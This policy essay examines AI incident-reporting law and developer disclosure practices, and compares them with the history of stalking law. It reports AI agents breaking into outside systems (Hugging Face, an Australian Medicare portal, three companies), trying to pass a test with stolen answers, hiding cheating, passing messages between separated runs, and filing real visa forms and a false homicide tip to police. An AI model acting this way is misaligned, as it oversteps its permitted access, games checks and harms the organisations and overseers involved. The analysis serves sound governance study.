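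The provisions on stolen weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so neither applies, even if OpenAI lost control completely.

The provision on catastrophic risk comes close to covering the event. The dangerous conduct it lists includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the event arguably involved both. But the event was too small to qualify, since it caused no casualties and only limited financial loss. California's legislators had therefore foreseen this kind of conduct, but made it reportable only once it had caused a disaster.

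The remaining category is deception, and Arnold and Llerena examine each of its elements. It isn't clear that the models deceived OpenAI. They bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means available, and the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception probably doesn't help OpenAI, because this test measured hacking ability on set tasks and wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy is that the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Autonomous hacking ability does make an AI system more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and a breach like this is still far from causing mass casualties.

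Arnold and Llerena conclude that the state definitions may not cover the event. California officials went further and said that it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047. Wiener now says that settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

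Arnold and Llerena mainly object that SB 53 puts the judgement before the report. Officials would need a report's details to judge whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event points to a greater risk of catastrophe. But under SB 53 the developer makes that judgement first, alone, and has to report only if the answer is yes. Even then, the report need contain little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies.

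This also affects what California can count. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual summary on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will cover the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition. The first official count could therefore be at or near zero, even though models from several companies broke into outside systems that year. Researchers will not be able to reclassify the incidents from the underlying reports, because the law exempts those reports from public records requests.

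### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI notified the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Commentators disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to the same article to support nearly the opposite claim, that the definition of a serious incident "arguably" would not cover the breach. They say it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. They add that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance.

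The text can be read either way. The definition covers harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", and a break-in at a company that stores other people's work might count as serious harm to property. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which would make little sense if they were never reportable. However, neither the Code nor the Commission's guidance can add a fifth harm to the four in the Act. A court's decision would probably depend largely on how badly Hugging Face was damaged, which is the kind of fact a report should supply.

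It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act defines a serious incident as the malfunction of an "AI system", while Article 55 regulates models, and one of the models involved was not yet on the market.

The AI Office has acted without settling either point. In October 2026 it sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, says that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Both Euronews and Fischer and Presta describe this as an investigation. By late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission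 had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Its question about the number of incidents suggests that it was not receiving complete reports.

Another case suggests that reporting depends heavily on how the company itself reads the law. In *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents this as a failure to comply with the rules, but notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an event must be before a company has to report it.

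### Which of these laws would catch a death linked to a chatbot?

The state laws almost certainly would not require a report if a user died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot that encouraged the idea. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the chatbot did not deceive its developer. One could try to call its replies a "loss of control" that caused a death, but the developer's lawyers would point out that a chatbot that agrees with its user too readily is behaving much as its training shaped it to.

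The catastrophic-risk provision would not cover suicides linked to companion apps, because it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries "arising from a single incident". Fifty-one suicides after 51 separate conversations would count as 51 incidents, each far below the threshold, even if the same fault in the same model contributed to all of them. The suicides would not obviously fit any of the three kinds of conduct either. SB 53 also imposes no reporting duty on many of the companies that make companion apps, because they have never trained a frontier model.

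The EU's definition is broader and includes the death of one person, even if the AI contributed only indirectly. But Article 73 would rarely apply, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and policing and does not mention companion chatbots. Under Article 55, a company such as OpenAI, which provides both the chatbot and the powerful model behind it, would have to report the death to the AI Office, within ten days if it follows the Code. If a small firm had built the chatbot on another company's model, the firm would have no duty under Article 55, and the model's developer might never hear of the death.

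The provider must also accept that its chatbot "led to" the death. Coders who apply the Georgetown taxonomy to public incidents face the same question about causation, but unlike a company facing a wrongful-death lawsuit, they have no stake in the answer. The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. Plaintiffs' lawyers may still treat it as one.

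Delusions without physical injury are a borderline case. The Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health", which the Code says includes mental health, so a psychotic episode that put someone in hospital might qualify. Colin's estrangement from his daughter would not qualify under any of these laws.

California has a separate law for companion chatbots. SB 243, as Newsom signed it in October 2025, requires operators to maintain a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Each report must describe the operator's protocols and state how many crisis referrals its chatbot made in the previous year.

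The report required by SB 243 does not have to mention deaths. It gives a regular count of how often users in distress come to the operator's attention, which public databases do not record, but the figure will be hard to interpret. Referrals could rise because more users are suicidal, because more people use the product, or because the operator has improved its detection. An operator whose chatbot missed every warning sign would report zero. The duty covers only the harm that legislators already knew about in 2025, so an operator whose users were developing delusions, with no talk of suicide, would have nothing to add to its report.

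Europe may eventually take up the subject too. Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts, discussed AI companions in November as a possible topic for future work.

### How wide should the trigger be?

New York briefly had a much wider reporting trigger. As first signed in December 2025, the RAISE Act required developers to report events suggesting that a model could cause "critical harm", which Sidhu and colleagues give as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists the Act's examples of such events, which include a critical failure of technical or organisational controls and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Both describe the Hugging Face breach rather well. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not point to critical harm, but that case would have been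 harder to make.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was objecting to the whole bill, including its definition of an incident. The amendments replaced the wide trigger with the four kinds of incident in California's law, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, less than four months before the breach. The timing made no practical difference, because the final law does not take effect until 2027.

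Hochul's reason is a serious one. Developers need to know what they must report, because failing to report in New York or Illinois risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Behaviour "other than at the request of a user" could include much of what an AI agent routinely does. An agent asked to fix one file, for example, will often open several others. Without some threshold of seriousness, a cautious company would report all of this behaviour, while a less cautious one would decide for itself what the legislature meant.

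Cautious companies may report too much, and the EU's draft guidance addresses this by setting a high threshold for violations of fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), which also discusses the danger of reporting fatigue, only large-scale interference with those rights would be reportable. But this limit works against the scheme's own purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists as its first objective an early warning system that lets authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns". If a hiring system rejects one qualified applicant because of her ethnicity, that is not large-scale interference. Forty such cases would form a pattern, but under the draft each provider could treat its own few cases as too small to report, and nobody would have a record of all forty.

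Reporting also takes up the time of people who may be busy containing the damage. Arnold and Llerena, who want wider triggers, accept this. They also warn that if a duty applies only to what a company finds in a risk assessment, the company has a reason to assess less. They propose setting broader triggers for duties that are easier to meet. A short notice takes little work, so the law can require one for a broad class of events, including unexpected ones, and reserve narrow definitions for more onerous disclosures. Fuller details could follow once the company has dealt with the problem, and companies could report less urgent events periodically, in anonymised batches.

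This seems right about the state laws as they stand. They require only three or four facts about an event, so a threshold as high as 50 casualties is hard to justify by the burden on developers. The argument from legal certainty is stronger, but it concerns penalties more than categories. A legislature could require reports of a vaguely defined class of events and punish only companies that concealed something in bad faith.

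GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, makes seven recommendations after the breach:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
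5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage candid, early reports by piloting safe harbours, which shield those who report from some of the consequences.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

Only the first two would change what companies have to report. The others concern what happens before and after a report, and GovAI has good reason to give them so much space. The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had breached, and the developers themselves. A victim like Hugging Face may notice a break-in but be unable to tell whose model was responsible. Better attribution would let outsiders discover incidents that the developer had missed or not disclosed.

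OpenAI has also asked for a wider trigger, though a more specific one. In August 2026 it called on California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor such models for anything that "could bypass" another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The word "could" might bring in some near misses. But the proposal describes what OpenAI's models had done the month before, so it would cover another breach like the one at Hugging Face but not an agent that damaged a public service without exposing confidential information.

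Legislatures usually add a reporting category after an event has shown the need for one. This isn't a bad method, since a specific clause is easy to obey and enforce, but it means that each new kind of event goes unreported at least once. Meanwhile, the state needs a way to handle the information it does receive. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count the method of triaging incident information among the design choices that will shape California's approach for years. They also regard SB 53 as a means of generating evidence for later laws. If that is the law's purpose, a trigger that only a known kind of catastrophe can meet is poorly suited to it.

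### Federal plans

The United States has no federal law that clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts, as Fischer and Presta noted on 30 November 2026. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with colleagues from both parties in July. Its definition of "critical safety incident", as given in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), resembles California's with the injury requirements removed. Unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control would each be enough. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of its four triggers require no harm at all. The Hugging Face breach would very likely have met the loss-of-control trigger, but a suicide linked to a chatbot still would not fit. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

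The executive branch has moved faster, though so far without legal force. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes its response in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted forms to a live government website. The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. It then assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to set up a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar events to federal officials.

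A day later, three federal agencies issued voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. The three were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). They define a "control incident" as a case in which an agent, without being told to, does something significant that undermines the limits or safeguards its operator had set. Such a case counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Actions that an attacker directs, for example by planting instructions for the agent to read, do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and they provide channels for reporting both.

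This definition would have covered the Hugging Face breach without any argument about deception or catastrophe. It depends on whether an agent did something its operator had not permitted, so nobody has to predict the resulting harm. It is therefore more open to unfamiliar events than the state lists are, but it covers only this one type of failure. If a chatbot harms a user while staying within its operator's rules, that is not a control incident, however new the harm.

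Hoefer also argues that a report of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew can help prevent the next incident, but is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies may therefore write less candidly as more people rely on their reports.

Federal rules could also change the state ones. Under Counsel Stack's text of SB 53's reporting section, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal standard must also require independent audits. If Michael's process produces reporting standards that California accepts, developers there could end up following a federal definition without a new vote by the state legislature.

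## How do AI developers decide which unexpected events to disclose?

When no law clearly covers an event, the developer decides whether to disclose it. Several developers faced this decision in 2026, after their models intruded on other organisations' systems during tests. Much of this section concerns OpenAI because it has published several of the policies it uses for these decisions.

### From an odd event to an announcement

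OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, outlines a plan for responding to AI safety incidents. The company may learn of an event from automated monitoring, an employee, a customer's support ticket, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and alert the relevant teams. A response team then contains the damage and looks for the root cause. The company also checks whether any law requires a report and whether any other outreach is "advisable".

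The plan covers more kinds of incident than the law does, so staff can investigate an event that no statute describes. But the framework doesn't include the plan's definition of an incident, its severity levels or its test for when outreach is advisable. If OpenAI says nothing about an event, outsiders can't tell whether staff decided not to disclose it or never noticed it.

Suppose the company behind Colin's chatbot used the same process, and his daughter sent her transcripts to customer support. Her ticket would count as a possible detection, but someone in support would have to recognise it as one. The framework covers four severe risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". Harmful manipulation seems the closest fit, but the framework's examples of it are influence operations and election interference. A busy support worker could easily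 close the ticket as a family quarrel.

The label that staff give an event also affects who hears about it. The technology news site SiliconANGLE describes two events that OpenAI handled differently. The company treated one as a security incident and told the public the next day. The other, its models' activity on a wiki, seemed less like news because it looked to OpenAI like another instance of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), which the company had already documented in its research. OpenAI conceded that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, including cases that don't resemble security incidents.

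### Which developers have a written standard?

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a standard for deciding which safety incidents to disclose. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, or within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which usually involve third parties, take longer. The company may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, though legal and security obligations can delay the details. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues reject their view that a case should be disclosed. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* also promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation.

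This process accommodates unfamiliar events better than the state laws do, because it starts with an employee's suspicion and the company says it favours transparency even when an event's significance is uncertain. The first six reports cover a wide range of behaviour. In one case, models left instructions for their future selves to cover up cheating. In another, models used an internal software repository to pass messages between training runs that the company had meant to keep separate. Nobody was hurt, and it is hard to see which state law would have required a report.

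The framework has limits. Its slowest track is for cases that involve third parties, who may need to hear quickly to protect themselves. The framework covers only misalignment, and none of the first six reports concerns harm to a user's mental health or relationships. It also can't help OpenAI detect incidents sooner. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six reports as covering behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, 11 months before publication. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI took several months to notice that incident.

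OpenAI also has an older policy, the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), for flaws that it finds in other people's software. OpenAI first reports a flaw privately, generally through the channel the recipient has set up for such reports, and doesn't commit to a strict timeline for publication. Keeping a software flaw private makes sense because announcing it before the owner has fixed it helps attackers. But the policy covers flaws that OpenAI discovers by reviewing or using software, and doesn't mention cases where a model has already exploited one without permission.

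Other developers had published less by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Some of these companies may have written one since. Anthropic and Google had narrower policies on informing governments. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level provides. Google said it aimed to share information if a model's capabilities posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both policies depend on a model's capabilities, so unexpected behavior by a less capable model would trigger neither.

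The large developers also exchange information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under a March 2025 agreement, they share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* explains that the scope is deliberately narrow to keep the exchange useful. An agent that escapes a test might fit the third category, but Colin's estrangement fits none of them.

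### Medicare, Gemini and the visa forms

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, Medicare, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.

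The email described a "security vulnerability", and OpenAI seems to have followed its usual practice for software flaws by privately emailing the system's owner. Services Australia also treated the email as a report of a software flaw. Its staff found it about 36 hours later in a daily sweep, then spent several days checking that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Each organisation handled an unfamiliar event through the nearest familiar procedure, much as a coder might file Colin's case under "property loss". A bug report would not normally require an urgent call to a minister, but this one also disclosed that an American company's AI agent had broken into a government system.

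In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI later called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and apologised. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company had held back because it wanted to finish investigating and give a full account. OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

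Less is known about the Google case. Fischer and Presta write that Gemini, Google's AI model, hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They don't say when the three companies found out, which matters more to those companies than the date of the public statement.

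Anthropic's case began with a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the practice version failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications. One was filed in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

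The company's October report also included an event that drew much more criticism. In July, a Claude model working on randomly selected web pages sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The list did not include submitting a form. Police software or staff flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

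| Case | Delay | Who told whom | Reason given for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | About eight weeks to discovery, then four weeks to the first notice | OpenAI emailed a public inbox; the prime minister told the public about two weeks later | OpenAI wanted to complete its investigation |
| Google and three companies | Nearly two months before the public heard | Google confirmed it after a newspaper asked | None in Fischer and Presta's account |
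| Anthropic and the visa forms | More than four months from the first application to the public report; at least five weeks from the last | Anthropic told the government and published a report | None in Hoefer's account |
| Anthropic and the homicide tip | About ten weeks to discovery, then one or two weeks to the first notice | Anthropic told the police and published a report | Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September |

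The Medicare breach and the homicide tip took about equally long to reach the organisations affected. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the Australian delay at 84 days, and the Philadelphia police waited 11 or 12 weeks. But OpenAI spent a third of that time deciding what to say, while Anthropic was unaware of the incident for nearly all of it. OpenAI would have missed a deadline that runs from discovery, such as California's 15 days, but Anthropic probably would not have. Such a deadline also does nothing to make companies look harder for incidents. The police didn't distinguish between slow detection and slow reporting, and called the delay in both "unacceptable".

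Anthropic looks better than Google here because it self-reported, but the events differ in seriousness. Unfinished visa applications are easier to disclose than a break-in at three companies. These are also only the cases that became public, so they can't show how often developers fail to disclose events.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to tell

OpenAI had some reason to investigate first, because early findings are often wrong, and a company that names the wrong victim or understates the damage has to correct itself later. The Frontier Model Forum argues that deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis, because otherwise authorities will get premature and unreliable reports. However, Arnold and Llerena propose a short notice first and the details later, which avoids this problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's Code of Practice takes this approach for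 serious incidents, with a prompt first report, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

The risk of liability mostly discourages disclosure. Hoefer's point that candour helps plaintiffs as well as engineers also applies to voluntary reports. The immediate risk of prosecution may be small, though, when a model breaks into a computer system. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American hacking law requires proof of intentional access, and when an agent acts by itself, it is unclear who is to blame. A company's lawyers will still worry about civil claims and about how a regulator might later use an admission.

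Concern for reputation can push a company towards disclosure or away from it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for both the delay and the generic inbox, and the breach strengthened his government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Earlier disclosure would probably have spared the company some of this. But a company has less reason to disclose an event that no one else is likely to reveal. Services Australia might eventually have traced the intrusion, whereas the State Department could have discarded 20 incomplete forms without asking who had sent them. Companies that search their records carefully will also find more embarrassing events, and will look worse than less careful companies if they publish them all.

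Developers may also hope to influence future rules, since legislators could copy a company's published definition of a reportable event. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its disclosures would inform "shared standards and regulations".

New laws can also discourage reporting. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid it. They recommend reducing the burden of filing reports and setting strong standards for handling conflicts of interest.

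The Frontier Model Forum wants to limit mandatory reporting to precisely defined incidents and leave most near misses to voluntary channels. It fears that a broad duty would make serious incidents harder to spot among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, but the concern is reasonable. However, the Forum wants definitions tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and an unforeseen event may match neither. Disclosure would then depend on the voluntary channels, and the Medicare case shows how slow those can be even when a company intends to tell someone.

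### What the October practices ask for

The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 deal mostly with what happens inside the company. According to Hoefer, they ask developers to:

- preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to tamper with;
- reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause;
- write a report on the incident afterwards;
- strengthen controls before the systems resume operation.

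Hoefer thinks a collection of reports on control incidents and near misses could help the government distinguish a new class of failure from one that existing cybersecurity practice can handle.

The request to keep evidence may be the most useful one for unfamiliar events. Nobody at OpenAI recognised the Medicare breach in June. The company found it later because it had kept records of its agents' runs and searched them after staff learned in July, from the Hugging Face breach, what to look for. Keeping chatbot conversations would help in the same way, although storing them for years would reduce users' privacy.

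One visa application in May was followed by 19 more in August, which shows why controls should improve before testing resumes. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

The practices would also draw attention to failed attempts, which a company might otherwise dismiss. Information Age reports that before the OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI judged this event too minor to meet its disclosure criterion because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That may fairly describe what the agent obtained, but the agent tried to get around one agency's restrictions and then succeeded at the next. This is a textbook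 near miss followed by an incident, and the agencies' definition of a near miss could well cover the first attempt.

### What outside investigators add

Outsiders can examine the company's own conduct, which an internal investigation into the root cause of a breach has little reason to dwell on. Most of what is known about the nine days inside the Australian government comes from the tabled documents, which the minister released after a senator, Fatima Payman, requested them. They also show that the company was not the only party concerned about timing, since officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in October. Parliament could ask him why the notice came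 late and went to a public inbox.

Affected organisations can also correct accounts of how much harm an event did. The police could establish that nobody had acted on the false tip, and the State Department could establish that its systems were intact. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police describe the false submission and criticise the delay, so readers don't have to rely on the company's assessment of what went wrong.

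Technical investigators need the cooperation of the company they are investigating. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published a technical report and also allowed METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Together, these are more credible than a company's account alone, but a company that grants access voluntarily can refuse it next time. GovAI's proposal to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events would prevent companies from refusing, though someone would still have to decide which unfamiliar events qualify.

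Matias and Zhang also point out that developers can't observe what happens when other people run a model with publicly downloadable weights, so an investigation that starts with the developer's logs may find nothing. They argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Investigators who ask a model to explain its actions therefore need independent records to check its answer.

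## What happened to stalking before and after it became a crime of its own?

Editors, legislators and developers all tend to classify harms by starting from a single event, which works badly for stalking. A man who telephones his former girlfriend, sends her flowers or parks in her street has done nothing remarkable on any one occasion. She is frightened because he has done all of these things for months after she told him to stop. In this respect stalking is closer to Colin's seven months with the chatbot than to a break-in at a software company. Stalking also has a long written record. No American state had a crime of stalking before 1990, and England and Wales did not name one until 2012, so we can compare what institutions did before and after they had the category.

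### Why the older offences missed it

Stalking is an old behaviour. *Stalkers and Their Victims* (Mullen, Pathé and Purcell, 2009) describes a novel that Louisa May Alcott wrote in 1866, in which a husband pursues his runaway wife and kills her. A publisher issued the novel in the 1990s with a cover that presented it as a story of stalking. Mullen and colleagues argue that once the behaviour had a name, people could quickly define it, prohibit it and study it. Hardly any research existed before then. *Stalking Policies and Research in the United States* (Tjaden, 2009) reports that a search of two indexes found only two references to stalking from before 1990.

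Prosecutors could charge other offences, including trespass, vandalism, threats, telephone harassment and breach of a protective order. Each covers a single kind of act, and much of what stalkers do is lawful or trivial when each act is judged alone. *Stalking*, a US Justice Department training text from NCJRS, explains that most of the behaviours carry no explicit threat on their own, but their number, nature and context may well imply one.

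The police therefore often told victims to wait. *I'll Be Watching You* (Montesino, 1993), a law review article, describes a young woman called Kimberly whom a stranger had pursued from state to state for eight years. He telephoned, wrote letters threatening to kidnap her, and left a bloody arrow in a tree at the end of her drive. He already had four convictions, yet the authorities told her family that they had to wait for him to "do something". This is the same mistake that the conscientious coder made in Colin's case. Each conviction dealt with only a piece of the man's behaviour, and none of them stopped the pursuit.

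### How English judges stretched assault to cover a silent telephone

An institution without the right category can reinterpret one that it has. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, did this in *R v Ireland; R v Burstow* (1997), a joint ruling on two appeals. Ireland had repeatedly telephoned three women over three months in 1994, mostly at night, and said nothing when they answered. Burstow could not accept that a woman had ended their relationship. Over eight months in 1995 he made silent and abusive calls to her, distributed offensive cards in her street, secretly photographed her family, kept appearing at her home and workplace, and sent her a menacing note. She developed a severe depressive illness.

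The charges did not depend on either man having touched anyone. A telecommunications law from 1984 covered persistent nuisance calls, but its maximum sentence of six months seemed too low for a caller who had made someone seriously ill. Prosecutors instead used the Offences against the Person Act 1861, whose drafters almost certainly weren't thinking of psychiatric illness. Both men pleaded guilty and then appealed on the law, so the judges had to decide whether the Act's wording could cover what the men had done.

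Lord Steyn, who gave the leading opinion, held that "bodily harm" includes a recognised psychiatric illness, because courts should read a statute of this type in light of current science, whatever its drafters had in mind. He then held that a person can "inflict" such harm without using force, which settled Burstow's appeal. Ireland's charge also required an assault, meaning an act that makes the victim fear immediate violence. He concluded that a silent call could be an assault, depending on the facts, because a woman who doesn't know what the caller will do next may fear that he is about to arrive at her door.

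Both convictions stood, but the reinterpretation left gaps. The judges endorsed an earlier ruling that fear, distress and panic are not bodily harm unless they are evidence of an identifiable clinical condition. These sections of the Act therefore did not cover the harm to a woman who was terrified but not ill. Lord Steyn also conceded that the need to show fear of immediate violence would complicate prosecutions of silent callers and stalkers. Lord Slynn added that this point had not come up for decision in Ireland's case.

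The ruling would have done little to help anyone count stalking. Ireland's conduct was recorded as three assaults occasioning actual bodily harm, and Burstow's as one count of inflicting grievous bodily harm. Those labels were correct in law, but they also covered violence such as pub fights, so a researcher looking for campaigns of harassment would have had to separate them out.

### Five murders and the "credible threat"

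In July 1989 an obsessed fan shot the actress Rebecca Schaeffer outside her apartment in California. Soon afterwards, former husbands or boyfriends killed four women in Orange County within six weeks. Tjaden writes that three of the four had told the police they feared for their safety and had obtained restraining orders, while Montesino says that all four had orders. The film industry and the wider public pressed for a law, and in 1990 the California legislature made stalking a separate crime.

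Other states soon copied it, and 29 passed stalking laws in 1992. By 1993 every state had some provision against stalking, though not always a new offence. The National Institute of Justice (1993) counted 48 states with stalking laws, while Maine relied on its terrorizing statute and Arizona on its harassment statute.

Under California's definition, a stalker had to follow or harass someone repeatedly and also make a "credible threat" of death or great bodily injury, with the intent and apparent ability to carry it out. Most early state laws contained a similar test. It excluded stalkers who never put a threat into words, so Ireland, who said nothing, would probably not have been guilty in California. Illinois went further and required the threat to come before the offender followed the victim. Montesino quotes a newspaper explaining that a man could go to a woman's house 50 times without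 it being stalking "until there's a threat". Part of the old problem therefore remained under the new laws, because the police still had to wait for one particular event.

In 1992 Congress, worried that states were passing flawed and unenforceable laws, ordered a model for them to follow. The result was the National Criminal Justice Association's *Project To Develop a Model Anti-Stalking Code for States* (1993). According to Tjaden, the code dropped the requirement of a credible threat. It instead covered anyone who, on two or more occasions, kept close to a person or conveyed threats, including threats "implied by conduct", in a way that would make a reasonable person fear injury or death. The code did not list forbidden acts, because a stalker could always find one that wasn't listed. Many states later amended their laws to match, and by 2009 most counted implicit threats.

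### Celebrities first, former partners later

In *Stalking Strangers and Lovers* (1995), the sociologists Lowney and Best ask why the category caught on when it did, after earlier claims about much the same behaviour had failed. They trace how the typical example changed in news broadcasts, talk shows, magazines, law journals and congressional hearings. Celebrity victims such as Schaeffer were important when the problem first emerged. Journalists, legislators and activists then began to link stalking to domestic violence, and the definition changed with the example. That link also brought in organisations that could campaign for laws. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, the word later came to cover any continuing harassment that creates fear, whoever the stalker is.

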